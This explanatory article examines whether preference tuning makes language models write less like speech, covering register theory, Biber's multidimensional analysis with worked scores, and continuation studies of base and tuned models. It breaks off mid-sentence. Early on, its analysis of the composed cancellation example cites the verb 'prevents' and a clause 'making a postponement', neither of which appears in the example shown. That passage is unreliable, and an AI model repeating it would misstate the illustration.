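# Preference tuning and spoken language: measuring changes of register in language models

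## What do register, base model and preference tuning mean?

People change their language with the occasion, and linguists call the resulting varieties registers. Examples include conversation, news reporting and academic prose. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, first learns from text in many registers. Its developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, partly through preference tuning, which uses judgments of which answers are better. The resulting assistants tend to write dense, noun-heavy prose, closer to a report than to conversation, and preference tuning is an obvious possible cause.

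A small case shows what "closer to a report" means. Suppose someone has to cancel a plan and tells a friend:

> Hey, I don't think I can make it on Saturday. My sister's car broke down and I sort of said I'd drive her to the airport. Could we do Sunday instead? I'm really sorry.

Composed prose could carry nearly the same news like this:

> My sister's car broke down and I've promised to take her to the airport, so I can't come on Saturday. It would be best to move it to Sunday.

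The two versions are about equally long, but their grammar is very different. The spoken version has five nouns and seven verbs with a tense or a modal, six of which have "I" or "we" as their subject. It also has three contractions, a question and a hedge ("sort of"). The composed version has eleven nouns and a single tensed verb, "prevents". Several of its nouns are nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "attendance" from "attend". It adds its last point in a participial clause, "making a postponement...", where a speaker would start a new sentence.

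Leech, in *English Grammar in Conversation*, found the same split when he compared conversation with fiction, news and academic writing in a corpus of about 40 million words. First- and second-person pronouns, questions and contractions were much more frequent in conversation, and hedges like "sort of" were rare outside speech and imitations of it. Phrases in conversation were about a third as long as in academic writing. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) quotes a sentence by OpenAI's GPT-4o with two participial clauses: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows."

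### Register and its neighbours

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use, including the purposes people have in it. To describe a register, an analyst sets out the situation, counts the words and structures that recur across many texts from it, and explains why they suit that situation. In face-to-face conversation people address each other, often about their own lives, so "I", "you" and questions are common. They are rare in news reports because a reporter addresses nobody in particular and gets no reply. Both registers use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions, so you can't identify a text's register from a single "I". An analyst may study a broad register such as academic prose, a narrower one within it such as medical research articles, or just the methods sections of those articles.

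Unlike register, dialect depends on who is speaking. It varies with region, class and ethnic group, and a speaker who says "y'all" may say it both at dinner and at work. Formality is only one property of a situation. A sermon and a research article are both formal, but only the preacher has the audience in the room. Individual style is the difference between how two people write in the same situation. Biber and Conrad attribute it to aesthetic preference, whereas register features serve a function in the situation.

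For *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 287 chatbot requests, each in Standard American English and six other varieties of English, including African American English and Colloquial Singapore English. They added an informal and a formal version in Standard English so they could test casual tone and dialect separately.

Register and dialect are harder to separate in practice. Leech's list of conversational features includes "ain't" and "y'all", since people use vernacular grammar mostly when they talk. A model that becomes less conversational would therefore probably lose dialect features too, even if nothing in its training targeted them.

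### Why talk and prose differ

Time is one reason. According to Chafe's 1980 paper *Should Computers Write Spoken Language?*, speakers produce language in bursts of about two seconds or six words and tend to string these together with "and". They have little attention to spare for elaborate syntax. Writing is far slower, and writers use the extra time to fold one idea inside another. The composed message above, for example, packs a broken car, a promise and a cancellation into one clause.

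Chafe's other reason is that a listener can nod, object or ask what the speaker means, while a writer's text has to make sense on its own to someone reading it later, elsewhere. Leech adds that people who share a setting and know what is being discussed can leave out the subject, as in "Doesn't matter", or say "it" for a thing in plain view. The friend in the example knows what was going to happen on Saturday, but a stranger would need to be told, which usually takes more nouns.

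Leech (2000), in *Grammars of Spoken English*, argues that speech and writing draw on the same basic grammatical repertoire but use it differently. Other linguists have argued that speech has a separate grammar. Counting is worthwhile because the same structures, such as noun phrases and relative clauses, occur in both speech and writing, so their frequencies can be compared. Douglas Biber's scales for placing texts between conversation and academic prose are based on such counts.

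"Speech" and "writing" should not be treated as two registers. Koch and Oesterreicher (2012), in *Language of Immediacy*, separate the medium, which is either sound or script, from conception, which can be more or less "spoken". They tentatively rank some kinds of discourse from most to least spoken in conception: intimate conversation, a phone call with a friend, the diary entry, the private letter, the job interview, the sermon, the lecture and administrative regulations. So a private letter is closer to conversation than a lecture is, even though the letter is written and the lecture is spoken. Koch and Oesterreicher present the ranking as idealized, and they base it on their view of the situations, not on counts. The distinction matters for language models because their output is mostly text. "Moving away from speech" means moving away from the conversational end of this range, whatever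 the medium.

A chatbot's answer is hard to place on the range from speech to writing. Chafe had already noticed this problem with the terminal on his desk, which printed written sentences but in quick, real-time exchanges with him. He rewrote one of its messages, a dense sentence about a command for managing print-style queues of files, as a dialogue that opened by asking whether the user wanted to know about the command. He thought the dialogue might be more comfortable to read, but said that this needed testing. Chat assistants take turns like a conversational partner, but people also ask them for essays and explanations, and no human register matches that mixture exactly. Whether a model is judged too far from speech therefore depends on which human texts it is compared with.

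### From base model to chat model

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Given a question, it may answer or add three more questions, since either could plausibly come next. Most of its training text is writing, and the speech it includes is largely public, such as interviews and speeches. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used a large English web corpus whose documents were automatically labelled by register. The corpus held about 695 billion tokens from wikis and information sites, 314 billion from discussion forums, and 32 billion from interviews and speeches.

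Post-training is everything that comes after the base model. *Tulu 3* and the later OLMo models, whose developers publish both the data and the intermediate versions, follow a sequence that makes the parts easy to see:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** rewards the model for reproducing example answers to example requests, token by token.
- **Preference tuning** rewards it for favouring the kind of answer that a judge, human or AI, picked over another.
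- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** rewards it for results that a program can check, such as the right number in a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests.

Preference tuning comes in two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict human judgments of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes preference data that compare the fine-tuned model's own answers with those of other language models.

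The stages overlap more than the list suggests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary text and then on a further 100 billion chosen to build particular skills. The second portion deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning, so the base model had already been trained on assistant-like text before tuning began. The reinforcement learning for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 covered general chat as well as mathematics and code, so a change of style at that stage could come from the chat training or from the training on mathematics and code.

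SFT can also give a model a style that came from another model's preference tuning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the SFT examples for OLMo 2 combined existing instruction datasets with synthetic data, which is text that language models generate. If a preference-tuned chat model writes the examples, a new model can pick up its style by imitating them.

Most published comparisons set a base model beside the chat model its developer released and treat everything in between as one step. Reinhart and colleagues did this with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They attribute the noun-heavy style to "instruction tuning", but point out that the developers have not publicly documented that tuning, so the cause cannot be narrowed down further. For GPT-4o they had no base model. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, compare seven tuned models with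 human texts in five registers and leave out base models because those tend not to follow instructions. Their design can measure how much a tuned model's texts differ from human ones, but not how much of that difference came from tuning.

Studies of this kind support claims about tuned models, meaning models that have been through all of post-training, but not about the effect of preference tuning alone. Measuring that effect requires testing the same model before and after the preference stage, as Kou and colleagues did with ten model lineages whose developers had released every stage.

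### Convergence, persona fidelity and homogenization

Convergence is the adjustment of one's language towards that of the person one is talking to. The idea comes from Howard Giles's work on how people accommodate each other. He also described divergence, where speakers accentuate the difference, and maintenance, where they keep to their own variety. Models can converge too much as well as too little. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found that ChatGPT matched its users' style more closely than people match each other, on measures such as the use of function words ("the", "of", "but"). A model could do this and still answer every dialect in Standard English, because matching function-word rates doesn't require matching dialect grammar.

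Persona fidelity is how closely a model told to speak as a certain person, or kind of person, matches how such people really speak. For example, in *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had two models write messages for a private German group chat and, in one condition, showed them other messages by the student they were to match. The model's messages have to be compared with real ones, since a model may produce a convincing stereotype that resembles no real person.

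Homogenization is a loss of variation, whether between texts, speakers, registers or models. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had three models rewrite thousands of human texts. Variation in writing complexity fell by 21–50%, although the texts mostly kept their meaning (summarized in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Some researchers call this loss "convergence". *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) uses the word to mean that a model's answers to the same question resemble one another, and the term does not involve the user's way of speaking.

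### The claim in three parts

The suspicion about preference tuning bundles together three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

The first is that a tuned model writes less like conversation than its base model does when both are given the same material.

The second is that outputs converge on one register, which is a claim about spread. Suppose that, on an invented scale where higher means more speech-like, a base model scores 30 when it continues a conversation, 0 for news and −15 for academic prose. If tuning lowered each score by 10 points, all three registers would be less speech-like but as far apart as before. If tuning brought all three to −5, they would have collapsed into one, and the academic prose would have become *more* speech-like. The average shift is −10 in both cases, so a study that reports only the average would miss the difference.

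The third claim is that preference tuning is the cause. This is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing the same model just before and just after that stage. If a model already writes dense prose after SFT and preference tuning makes it no denser, the claim fails for that model, however large the total change from base to chat. The one complication would be if an earlier, preference-tuned model wrote the fine-tuning examples, and checking for that requires the training data as well as the output.

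## How do linguists measure how speech-like a text is?

The standard method is multidimensional analysis, which Douglas Biber set out in his 1988 book *Variation across Speech and Writing*. It scores a text on a few scales, each combining grammatical features that tend to occur in the same texts. The first scale has conversation at one end and academic prose and official documents at the other, so it comes closest to measuring how speech-like a text is.

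Biber combined features because any single one is a poor guide to how speech-like a text is. A memoir may have as many first-person pronouns as a phone call, and a newspaper that bans contractions will have none even in a chatty column. If a text has many contractions, many questions, a lot of "I think" and few nouns, it's much harder to attribute the pattern to topic or house style.

### Finding the dimensions

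Biber analyzed 481 spoken and written texts of British English in 23 genres, including conversation, radio broadcasts, press reports and academic prose. Biber and Finegan (1989) summarize his analysis in *Drift and the Evolution of English Style*.

A computer program tagged each word in the texts with its part of speech, then searched the texts for 67 features. Most are grammatical, such as tenses, pronouns, questions, passives and types of subordinate clause. The two that concern vocabulary are average word length and the type/token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

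Some of the features are little more than word lists. Lancaster University's *Conversation and speech in American English*, a teaching unit on the method, lists 35 "private verbs", which mostly describe mental states and acts, such as "think", "know", "feel" and "guess". The list also includes "demonstrate", "indicate" and "imply", so "the results indicate" in a chemistry paper counts towards the same total as "I guess". Other features require the program to detect an omission. In "I think it's funny", the speaker has dropped "that" after "think", and students following the Lancaster unit need eight searches to find such cases.

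Longer texts usually contain more of each linguistic feature, so Biber converted the counts to rates per 1,000 words. Twelve contractions in a 600-word text give a rate of 20.

He then ran a factor analysis, a statistical procedure that looks for variables that rise and fall together. Texts with many contractions, for instance, also tend to have many private verbs and few nouns. Factor analysis accounts for such correlations with a small number of underlying variables, called factors. In simplified form, the model for each feature is:

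> standardized rate of the feature = (loading on factor 1 × factor 1) + (loading on factor 2 × factor 2) + ... + a remainder

A loading is a number, usually between −1 and 1, that shows how closely a feature follows a factor. Two features with large loadings of the same sign tend to be frequent in the same texts. If the signs differ, one feature tends to be rare where the other is common. Biber and Finegan ignore loadings between −0.35 and 0.35 when they interpret a factor.

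The computer produces lists of features, called factors, but doesn't name them. To name them, Biber assumed that features occur together because they serve a common purpose, then worked out what that purpose might be. He calls a factor with a name and an interpretation a dimension. Interpreting the factors relies more on judgment than the other steps do, and a linguist could accept the statistical grouping but disagree with the label.

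### The six dimensions

| Dimension | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved or informational production | Private verbs, contractions, present tense, "I", "you" | Nouns, prepositions, long words, varied vocabulary, adjectives before nouns |
| 2. Narrative or non-narrative concerns | Past tense, third-person pronouns, verbs such as "say" and "promise" | None |
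| 3. Explicit or situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalizations | Adverbs of time and place, other adverbs |
| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | Infinitives, "will", "should", "if", verbs such as "urge" | None |
| 5. Abstract or non-abstract information | Passives, linking words such as "therefore" | None |
| 6. On-line informational elaboration | "That" clauses after verbs and adjectives, "this" or "those" before a noun | None |

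"On-line" in the sixth label predates the web and means that the speaker is composing in real time, as in an unscripted speech. The Lancaster unit also lists a seventh dimension, academic hedging, but its only important feature is the verbs "seem" and "appear", and most studies use only the first six.

The plus and minus signs on these scores are arbitrary. In the 1988 book, conversation has a high positive score on the first dimension. Biber and Finegan reversed that scale a year later, making conversation strongly negative. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) keeps the 1988 direction for the first dimension but makes situation-dependent reference the positive end of the third. Anyone comparing two studies needs to check each scale's direction before reading a minus sign as "less like speech". The scores below follow the 1988 book,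 so a higher score on the first dimension means a more involved text.

### Involved against informational

The first dimension has 28 features, 23 of them on the involved side. Private verbs have the largest loading, at 0.96, followed by dropped "that" (0.91), contractions (0.90), and present-tense verbs and second-person pronouns (both 0.86). First-person pronouns rank lower, at 0.74. Other involved features include "not", the pronoun "it", "because", hedges such as "sort of", emphatics such as "really", and questions with "what" or "who". Prepositions at the end of a clause ("Where did you get it from?") have the smallest loading among the involved features, at 0.43.

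The informational side has only five features. Nouns are the strongest, with a loading of −0.80. Word length follows at −0.58, then prepositions and the type/token ratio (both −0.54), and adjectives before a noun (−0.47).

Biber and Finegan explain the involved features in two ways. Some, such as "I", "you", questions and "really", express feelings or address another person. Others, such as dropping "that" or saying "She did" instead of repeating the full verb, make the language shorter and less precise, which suits people who are short of time and share a context. Writers of informational text use nouns, adjectives and prepositions to pack detail into a phrase, as in "new fire safety rules for small schools in rural areas". They also need time to find long, exact words and to avoid repeating themselves.

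One score reflects both a text's purpose and the conditions in which someone produced it, and these can push the score in opposite directions. Spontaneous speeches get middling scores because the speaker wants to inform an audience but has to find the words on the spot. Personal letters get similar scores because the writer has time to revise but has a personal purpose.

A language model's score on this dimension shows which human registers its text resembles. Biber and Finegan's explanation of why people write or speak that way doesn't necessarily apply to the model, because it doesn't have to find words while a listener waits, as a human speaker does.

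### Calculating a score

Nouns are far more common than questions in almost any text, so adding up raw rates would mostly measure nouns. To prevent this, analysts standardize each rate against a set of texts:

> z = (rate in this text − mean rate in the corpus) ÷ standard deviation in the corpus

The standard deviation measures how widely the texts in the corpus differ from one another. A z of 2 for contractions means that the text's rate is two standard deviations above average. The score on a dimension is then:

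> dimension score = sum of z for the positive features − sum of z for the negative features

In Biber and Finegan's procedure, the loadings determine which features go into the sum and whether each is added or subtracted, but every included feature has equal weight. A private verb gets no extra weight for having the largest loading. Nieth and colleagues describe dimension scores as combinations that use the published weights, and multiplying each z-score by its loading would give different results from Biber and Finegan's procedure. A score of zero means only that the text matches the corpus average.

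Here are two 50-word passages about the same problem. The first is a message to a friend:

> I think the boiler's broken. I don't know what happened. It was still fine on Tuesday, and then this morning there wasn't any hot water. I'm not freezing or anything, but can you call that plumber you like? I guess he's expensive, but it really can't wait until the weekend.

The second could come from a letting agent's report:

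> The boiler in the upstairs flat failed on Wednesday, and the tenant has reported a loss of hot water. An engineer from the gas company will inspect it before the weekend. The likely cause is a worn valve, which the landlord has replaced in two similar flats at that address.

The table scores them on five of the 28 features. In a 50-word text, each occurrence adds 20 to the rate per 1,000 words. The means and standard deviations are round numbers chosen for illustration, not Biber's published values.

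| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Message: rate | Message: z | Report: rate | Report: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private verbs | 20 | 10 | 60 | +4.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Contractions | 20 | 20 | 120 | +5.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| First-person pronouns | 30 | 25 | 80 | +2.0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Nouns | 180 | 40 | 120 | −1.5 | 300 | +3.0 |
| Prepositions | 110 | 25 | 40 | −2.8 | 140 | +1.2 |

The message's three involved features add up to 11.0 and its two informational ones to −4.3, so its score is 11.0 − (−4.3) = 15.3. The report's sums are −4.2 and 4.2, so its score is −4.2 − 4.2 = −8.4. The message's low counts of nouns and prepositions add 4.3 points to its score, and the report's low counts of involved features take 4.2 points off its score.

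Neither passage is long enough for a real analysis. If the friend had written "He's probably expensive" instead of "I guess he's expensive", the message would have lost a private verb and a pronoun, and its score would have dropped by nearly three points. The same edit in a 400-word text would lower the score by about a third of a point. Nieth and colleagues report that the features are stable in texts of 400 tokens or more, and they cut their human and generated texts to that length, allowing up to 440 tokens to complete the last sentence. Most chat messages are far shorter. An analyst can join many of them before scoring, but the result then describes the collection and is of little use for judging any one message.

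### Where speech and writing fall

The first dimension spreads English registers out widely. University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English* reproduces a chart by Susan Conrad and Biber on which these are the approximate mean scores:

| Register | Position on the first dimension |
|---|---|
| Telephone and face-to-face conversation | Near 35 |
| Personal letters, spontaneous speeches, interviews | Between 15 and 20 |
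| Romance fiction, prepared speeches | Between 0 and 5 |
| General fiction, broadcasts | Between −5 and 0 |
| Academic prose, press reportage | About −15 |
| Official documents | Below academic prose |

About 50 points separate conversation from academic prose. General fiction is much closer to academic prose than to conversation. Novels contain a lot of dialogue, but they also describe settings and characters' movements, which requires nouns.

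The chart also shows that the dimension doesn't divide speech from writing. Personal letters score slightly higher than interviews, and romance fiction scores higher than broadcasts. These are averages, so individual texts may overlap even more.

The other dimensions don't cleanly separate speech from writing either. On the narrative dimension, romance fiction scores high, while broadcasts score low, as does academic prose, one of the most bookish written registers. The sixth dimension identifies informational language that speakers produce in real time, a description that doesn't fit most conversation between friends. Biber concluded that no single dimension separates all speech from all writing. His counts therefore support Koch and Oesterreicher's distinction between medium and conception.

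Biber and Finegan compare "oral" and "literate" styles using the first, third and fifth dimensions. An oral text is involved, relies on the situation to make its references clear, and avoids abstract, passive-heavy language. A text can be oral on one of these dimensions and literate on another. For example, a friendly explanation of tax law might address the reader as "you" throughout and still be full of passives.

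Biber and Finegan used the three dimensions to follow English fiction, essays and letters over four centuries. All three moved towards speech, becoming more involved, less elaborated in their references and less abstract, though at different rates and to different extents. The method can therefore detect a gradual change in register, which is encouraging for a study of language models, but the human standard for comparison also changes over time.

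### Old British texts as a yardstick

Biber's written texts came mainly from the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen corpus, which contains British texts published in 1961. His spoken texts came mainly from the London-Lund corpus, which is also British. Neither corpus contains emails, forum posts or text messages. The average of these texts may therefore be a poor zero point for judging a chatbot that writes in American English.

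For many purposes the age of the scale matters little, because if an analyst scores a model's text and a recent human text in the same way, the difference between them doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set. Milička and colleagues make this kind of comparison with BE21, a corpus of contemporary British English. Comparing a model directly with the published averages can mislead. A model that scored −5 when asked for a news report would look ten points more involved than the press reports on the Bamberg chart, but today's journalists might also score −5.

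Even with recent comparison texts, the choice and weighting of the features still come from the older corpus. In the original analysis, dropped "that" tended to appear in the same texts as contractions and private verbs. If the three no longer appear together in online writing, adding them into one score makes less sense there. A new factor analysis of newer texts would fix this, but its dimensions wouldn't match the old ones exactly, so its scores couldn't be compared with four decades of earlier results.

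Researchers can also keep Biber's features and standardize them against different texts. The Lancaster unit uses 125 texts of American conversation, public speech and academic prose, about 506,000 words. Nieth and colleagues standardize separately within each register, using their human texts from that register. A noun rate one standard deviation above the mean for human conversation may still be low for English as a whole, so scores from the two approaches aren't directly comparable, even though both use the same 67 features. In their main comparison, Nieth and colleagues measure the distance between human and generated texts on all 67 features at once instead of using dimension scores.

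### Counting errors

Biber's own tagger isn't available to most researchers. *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)* explains that Biber published his search rules in an appendix, so a skilled programmer can reconstruct the program. Several people have done so, but their versions count some features differently. For instance, according to pybiber's list of *feature categories*, its type/token ratio includes punctuation marks, whereas the Lancaster unit takes its ratio from a different program's word lists.

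Some features are hard for any program to find. R Documentation's *BNCbiber*, a table of feature rates for every document in the British National Corpus, leaves out two of Biber's 67 features because the automatic searches for them were too inaccurate. The two are dropped "that" (number 60 on his list) and the joining of whole clauses with "and" or similar words (number 65). Both belong to the involved, more conversational side of the first dimension, and dropped "that" has the second-largest loading on that dimension.

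Comparisons between texts can be fair even when a program miscounts, as long as its errors are spread evenly across them. This is the usual defence, and the Lancaster unit relies on it while acknowledging that its searches miss some cases and produce false matches. Even errors are plausible for two sets of edited articles, but less plausible when one side of the comparison is a language model. The documentation for pybiber, a free tool for counting Biber's features, warns that irregular spelling and unusual punctuation may make its counts unreliable. Both are much more common in people's messages than in chatbots' answers. If a tagger misses "dont" as a contraction in a human message but catches "don't" in the model's version, the human will seem less conversational than they were.

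A researcher can test for this by correcting the tags by hand in a sample from each side and comparing the error rates. If the rates differ, the researcher needs to correct the counts before interpreting the scores.

### What the features leave out

Biber's list covers grammar and vocabulary. It has no feature for pauses, fillers such as "um", repairs such as "on Tues— no, Wednesday", or how speakers take turns. The Lancaster unit's list of discourse markers consists of "well", "anyway", "anyways" and "anyhow". No feature covers "yeah" or "oh", which can make up an entire turn in a conversation.

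Some habits of speech make a text score as less speech-like. Leech noted that speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence. "Can't make Saturday" is at least as casual as "I can't make Saturday", but it scores lower because it has one fewer first-person pronoun.

One reply is that these omissions make it possible to compare speech with writing. A personal letter has no turns and few fillers, so a scale that depended on them would only separate recordings from documents. Since chatbots mostly produce text, grammar is also the aspect of speech that they could most easily share with people. This is a good reason to use the scale for written chat. But a high score doesn't justify calling a generated dialogue "like real conversation", because two characters could speak in perfectly involved sentences and never interrupt, mishear or correct each other.

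A text can also pick up involved features on the surface while keeping the structure of dense prose:

> We don't think the committee's revised timetable for the replacement of the station's ticket barriers, which it's publishing on Friday, shows the contractor's aware of the noise limits that the council's set for overnight work near homes.

This sentence has four contractions, two private verbs ("think" and "shows") and two places where the writer has dropped "that". But it doesn't sound like speech, because the subject of "shows" is 17 words long and contains a relative clause. According to Chafe, people usually speak in bursts of six words, about a third of that length. A speaker would more likely say that there's a new timetable, that it's coming out on Friday, and that the builders don't seem to know about the noise rules.

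Adding 16 contractions to a 400-word report and deleting "that" in four places would raise its score by about four points. Each set of edits adds about two points, using the illustrative standard deviation of 20 for contractions and an equally rough 5 for dropped "that". Academic prose is 50 points away from conversation, so the other features partly protect the score from such editing. But four points could matter in a study that reports small differences. Milička and colleagues found that the later part of human texts scored on average 1.5 points lower on this dimension than the opening part.

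This problem is easy to spot if researchers publish the rates of individual features alongside the total. If contractions have become more frequent but the rates of nouns, prepositions and adjectives have not changed, the text has gained some markers of speech but kept the phrases of an essay. A model might also use fewer contractions because its developers wanted a more formal tone, with no change in its sentence structure. In both cases the total score is accurate, but describing the text as "more like speech" or "less like speech" would be misleading.

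### Tools, and languages other than English

Researchers no longer need to write their own tagger. Nini's Multidimensional Analysis Tagger (MAT) is a free program that tags English texts, plots them on Biber's 1988 dimensions and finds the closest of his 1989 text types. It uses the Stanford Tagger to identify parts of speech. Pybiber counts the features in Python, using models from the language-processing library spaCy. Lancaster University also offers a free tool that compares MAT's output with Biber's dimensions, though according to its instructions, full comparability would need output from Biber's own tagger.

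Milička and colleagues used MAT, while Nieth and colleagues used pybiber. Small differences between their results could come from the software, so it's safer to compare models within one study than across the two.

None of these programs can be pointed at another language, because both the features and the way they group together depend on the grammar. Czech speakers often leave out subject pronouns, since the verb ending shows who is acting, so a count of "I" would mean something different there. Václav Cvrček and colleagues therefore ran a new factor analysis, with 137 features, on Koditex, a varied corpus of Czech. Milička and colleagues list the eight dimensions that came out of it:

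| Czech dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dynamic | Static |
| 2 | Spontaneous | Prepared |
| 3 | More cohesion | Less cohesion |
| 4 | Many themes | One theme |
| 5 | Addresses the reader or listener more | Addresses them less |
| 6 | General | Particular |
| 7 | Looks forward | Looks back |
| 8 | Expresses attitudes | Reports facts |

Spontaneity and addressing another person both contribute to the score on Biber's first dimension in English, but the Czech model treats them as separate dimensions. An unscripted monologue and a carefully written letter to a friend might get similar scores in English, but should get different scores on the Czech dimensions. A researcher who finds that a language model has become "less like speech" in both languages would have to say which of the Czech dimensions changed, and it might not be the one labelled "spontaneous".

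## Do tuned models write less like speech than their base models?

When continuing a piece of human English, most tuned models write more densely than the human did, while base models usually stay closer to the human's style. It is less certain whether tuned models also become less conversational, because only one of the two main studies scored texts on Biber's first dimension, and that study used no speech.

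Both studies use a continuation test. The researchers cut a human text in two, give a model the first part, and compare its continuation with the human's second part. Both parts of the human text have the same author, subject and register, so those can't explain much of the difference between the two continuations. If the researchers just asked for "a news report", the model could pick a different subject or sort of report.

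### Llama 3 before and after tuning

Reinhart and colleagues began with 12,000 English texts in six categories: academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, TV and film scripts, and spoken word, which includes podcast transcripts. They took two consecutive pieces of about 500 words from each text. They gave the first piece to six models and asked each to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. Four of the models were the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

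Sometimes a model refused or gave a short, unusable answer. The researchers kept a text only when all six models had produced a usable continuation, which left 8,290 complete sets. They then counted 66 of Biber's features in every continuation. For GPT-4o they highlight these differences:

| Feature | GPT-4o's rate compared with the human rate | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 5.3 times | 1.38 |
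| "That" clauses as subject | 2.6 times | 0.77 |
| Nominalizations | 2.1 times | 1.23 |
| Words or phrases joined by "and" | 1.9 times | 0.81 |

Cohen's d is the average difference between the model's text and the matching human text, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. It measures how consistent the difference is across pairs. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 1.38 means GPT-4o used more participial clauses than the human in about 92% of the pairs. The figure for "that" clauses would be about 78%.

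All four tuned models used participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate and nominalizations at 1.5 to 2 times. The two Llama base models were much closer to the human rates. Each base model and its tuned version share the same original training, so most of the difference must have arisen after that training or from the way the two kinds of model respond to the test.

Larger models wrote no more like the humans than smaller ones did. The style of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models was much the same as that of the 8-billion ones, and GPT-4o's was much the same as GPT-4o Mini's. The larger versions do better on other tasks, so a simple lack of ability probably doesn't explain the style.

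Vocabulary changed too. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the humans and "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its texts, 155 times as often. The tuned Llama models overused some of the same words, though less, and used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. The words the base models overused most look more like accidents. "Deborah" tops the list for the smaller base model, mainly because a single text repeated the name 308 times.

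The researchers also trained classifiers to predict from the Biber features whether a human or a particular model wrote a text. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were typically right 93–98% of the time, even when trained on one collection and tested on another, drawn from the Corpus of Contemporary American English. The lasso, a simpler method that adds up weighted features and drops the unhelpful ones, was about as accurate on the tuned models but was right only about 75% of the time on the Llama base models, where chance is 50%.

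So base models don't write exactly like people either. Unlike the lasso, a random forest can use combinations of features, which suggests that base models use each feature at roughly the human rate but combine features in ways that people don't. For example, a base model might mix the questions of an interview with the nominalizations of a report in the same text.

Tuned models from different companies seem to share some features of style. Classifiers trained to detect the tuned models also did better than chance at detecting scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, which they had not been trained on, although their accuracy fell a lot. Classifiers trained on the Llama base models did no better than chance on these abstracts.

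### Dense, but how conversational?

None of the four features in the table belongs to Biber's first dimension. Nominalizations count towards his third dimension, as a sign of explicit reference. They tend to be long words, so using more of them would lower a text's score on the first dimension a little, but a writer could double their number without removing any contractions, questions or uses of "I think".

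GPT-4o used passives without an agent, as in "the samples were heated", about half as often as the humans did. Academic prose is full of these passives, so GPT-4o doesn't simply write everything as academic prose. Joining whole clauses with "and" is an involved feature, and both GPT-4o models used it less than people did, but all the Llama models, including the tuned ones, used it more. This result is weak evidence because programs count the feature inaccurately.

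Reinhart and colleagues say that the noun-heavy style persists when the models continue informal speech. But the rates above are averages over all six categories, so they can't show how much the style shifted in podcasts compared with research articles. The other main study is more useful for positions on the first dimension.

### Sixteen models on Biber's dimensions

*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) describes the corpora that the team built for this second study. The English corpus starts from the 500 texts of BE21. The team gave each model the first 500 words of a text and kept the rest, usually about 1,500 words, for comparison. They repeated this in Czech with 676 texts from Koditex. The 16 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and the newest was GPT-4.5.

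In English, most models moved towards the informational end of the first dimension, but by very different amounts. The shift towards explicit reference on the third dimension was more consistent and often very strong. This shift agrees with Reinhart and colleagues' finding on nominalizations. Scores barely changed on the narrative dimension and on the sixth dimension, which measures information composed in real time.

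The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to the humans overall. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts. The other base model, OpenAI's older davinci-002, did very well on explicit reference, where most of the newer models failed. According to the team, the likely reasons are that it was never tuned and that it was the last of the models trained without text written by earlier language models, but one model isn't enough to tell which of these matters.

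One of their examples is a memoir in which the author explains how she used to say "hope so" as a sort of apology. Llama continued with "A kind of fear, really, of putting too much on the line", which could easily come from someone talking. GPT-4.5 wrote about "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and called it "brave, grounding, life-giving". Adjectives before a noun lower a text's score on the first dimension.

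Stock phrases also distinguish tuned models from base models. The phrase "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in the generated English texts and never in BE21. Milička and colleagues found it mainly in tuned models from several companies and rarely or never in base models. They suspect that it spreads when developers tune one model on text generated by another.

Llama 3.1 is the only true pair of base and tuned models in these results. Davinci-002 has no tuned counterpart in the set. The team also compares the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version that just completes text, which they treat as a base model. But they say in their description of the corpora that this version is instruction-tuned too. All the pairs in Reinhart and colleagues' study are also Llama 3 models, so the two main studies together cover the tuning of one company's models.

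Even the Llama 3.1 pair needs to be compared with care, because the tuned model failed completely on some texts. These failures cluster at about −30 on the first dimension, well below ordinary academic prose. If a tenth of the texts fell from −10 to −30, the average would drop by two points even if the model had continued all the others perfectly. Readers can look at the individual texts on the Czech National Corpus' public website, *Interpretable benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, where clicking on a model's average opens a plot with one dot per text.

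### A score that grows with the corpus

The benchmark doesn't report shifts in ordinary dimension points. For each dimension, the team divides a model's shift by a standard error:

> normalized shift = average difference between model and human ÷ standard error of the difference between the two parts of the human texts

The idea behind this is reasonable. People don't write the second part of a text exactly like the first, so a model shouldn't be penalized for varying as much as they do. But a standard error describes how precisely an average is known, and it shrinks as the number of texts grows:

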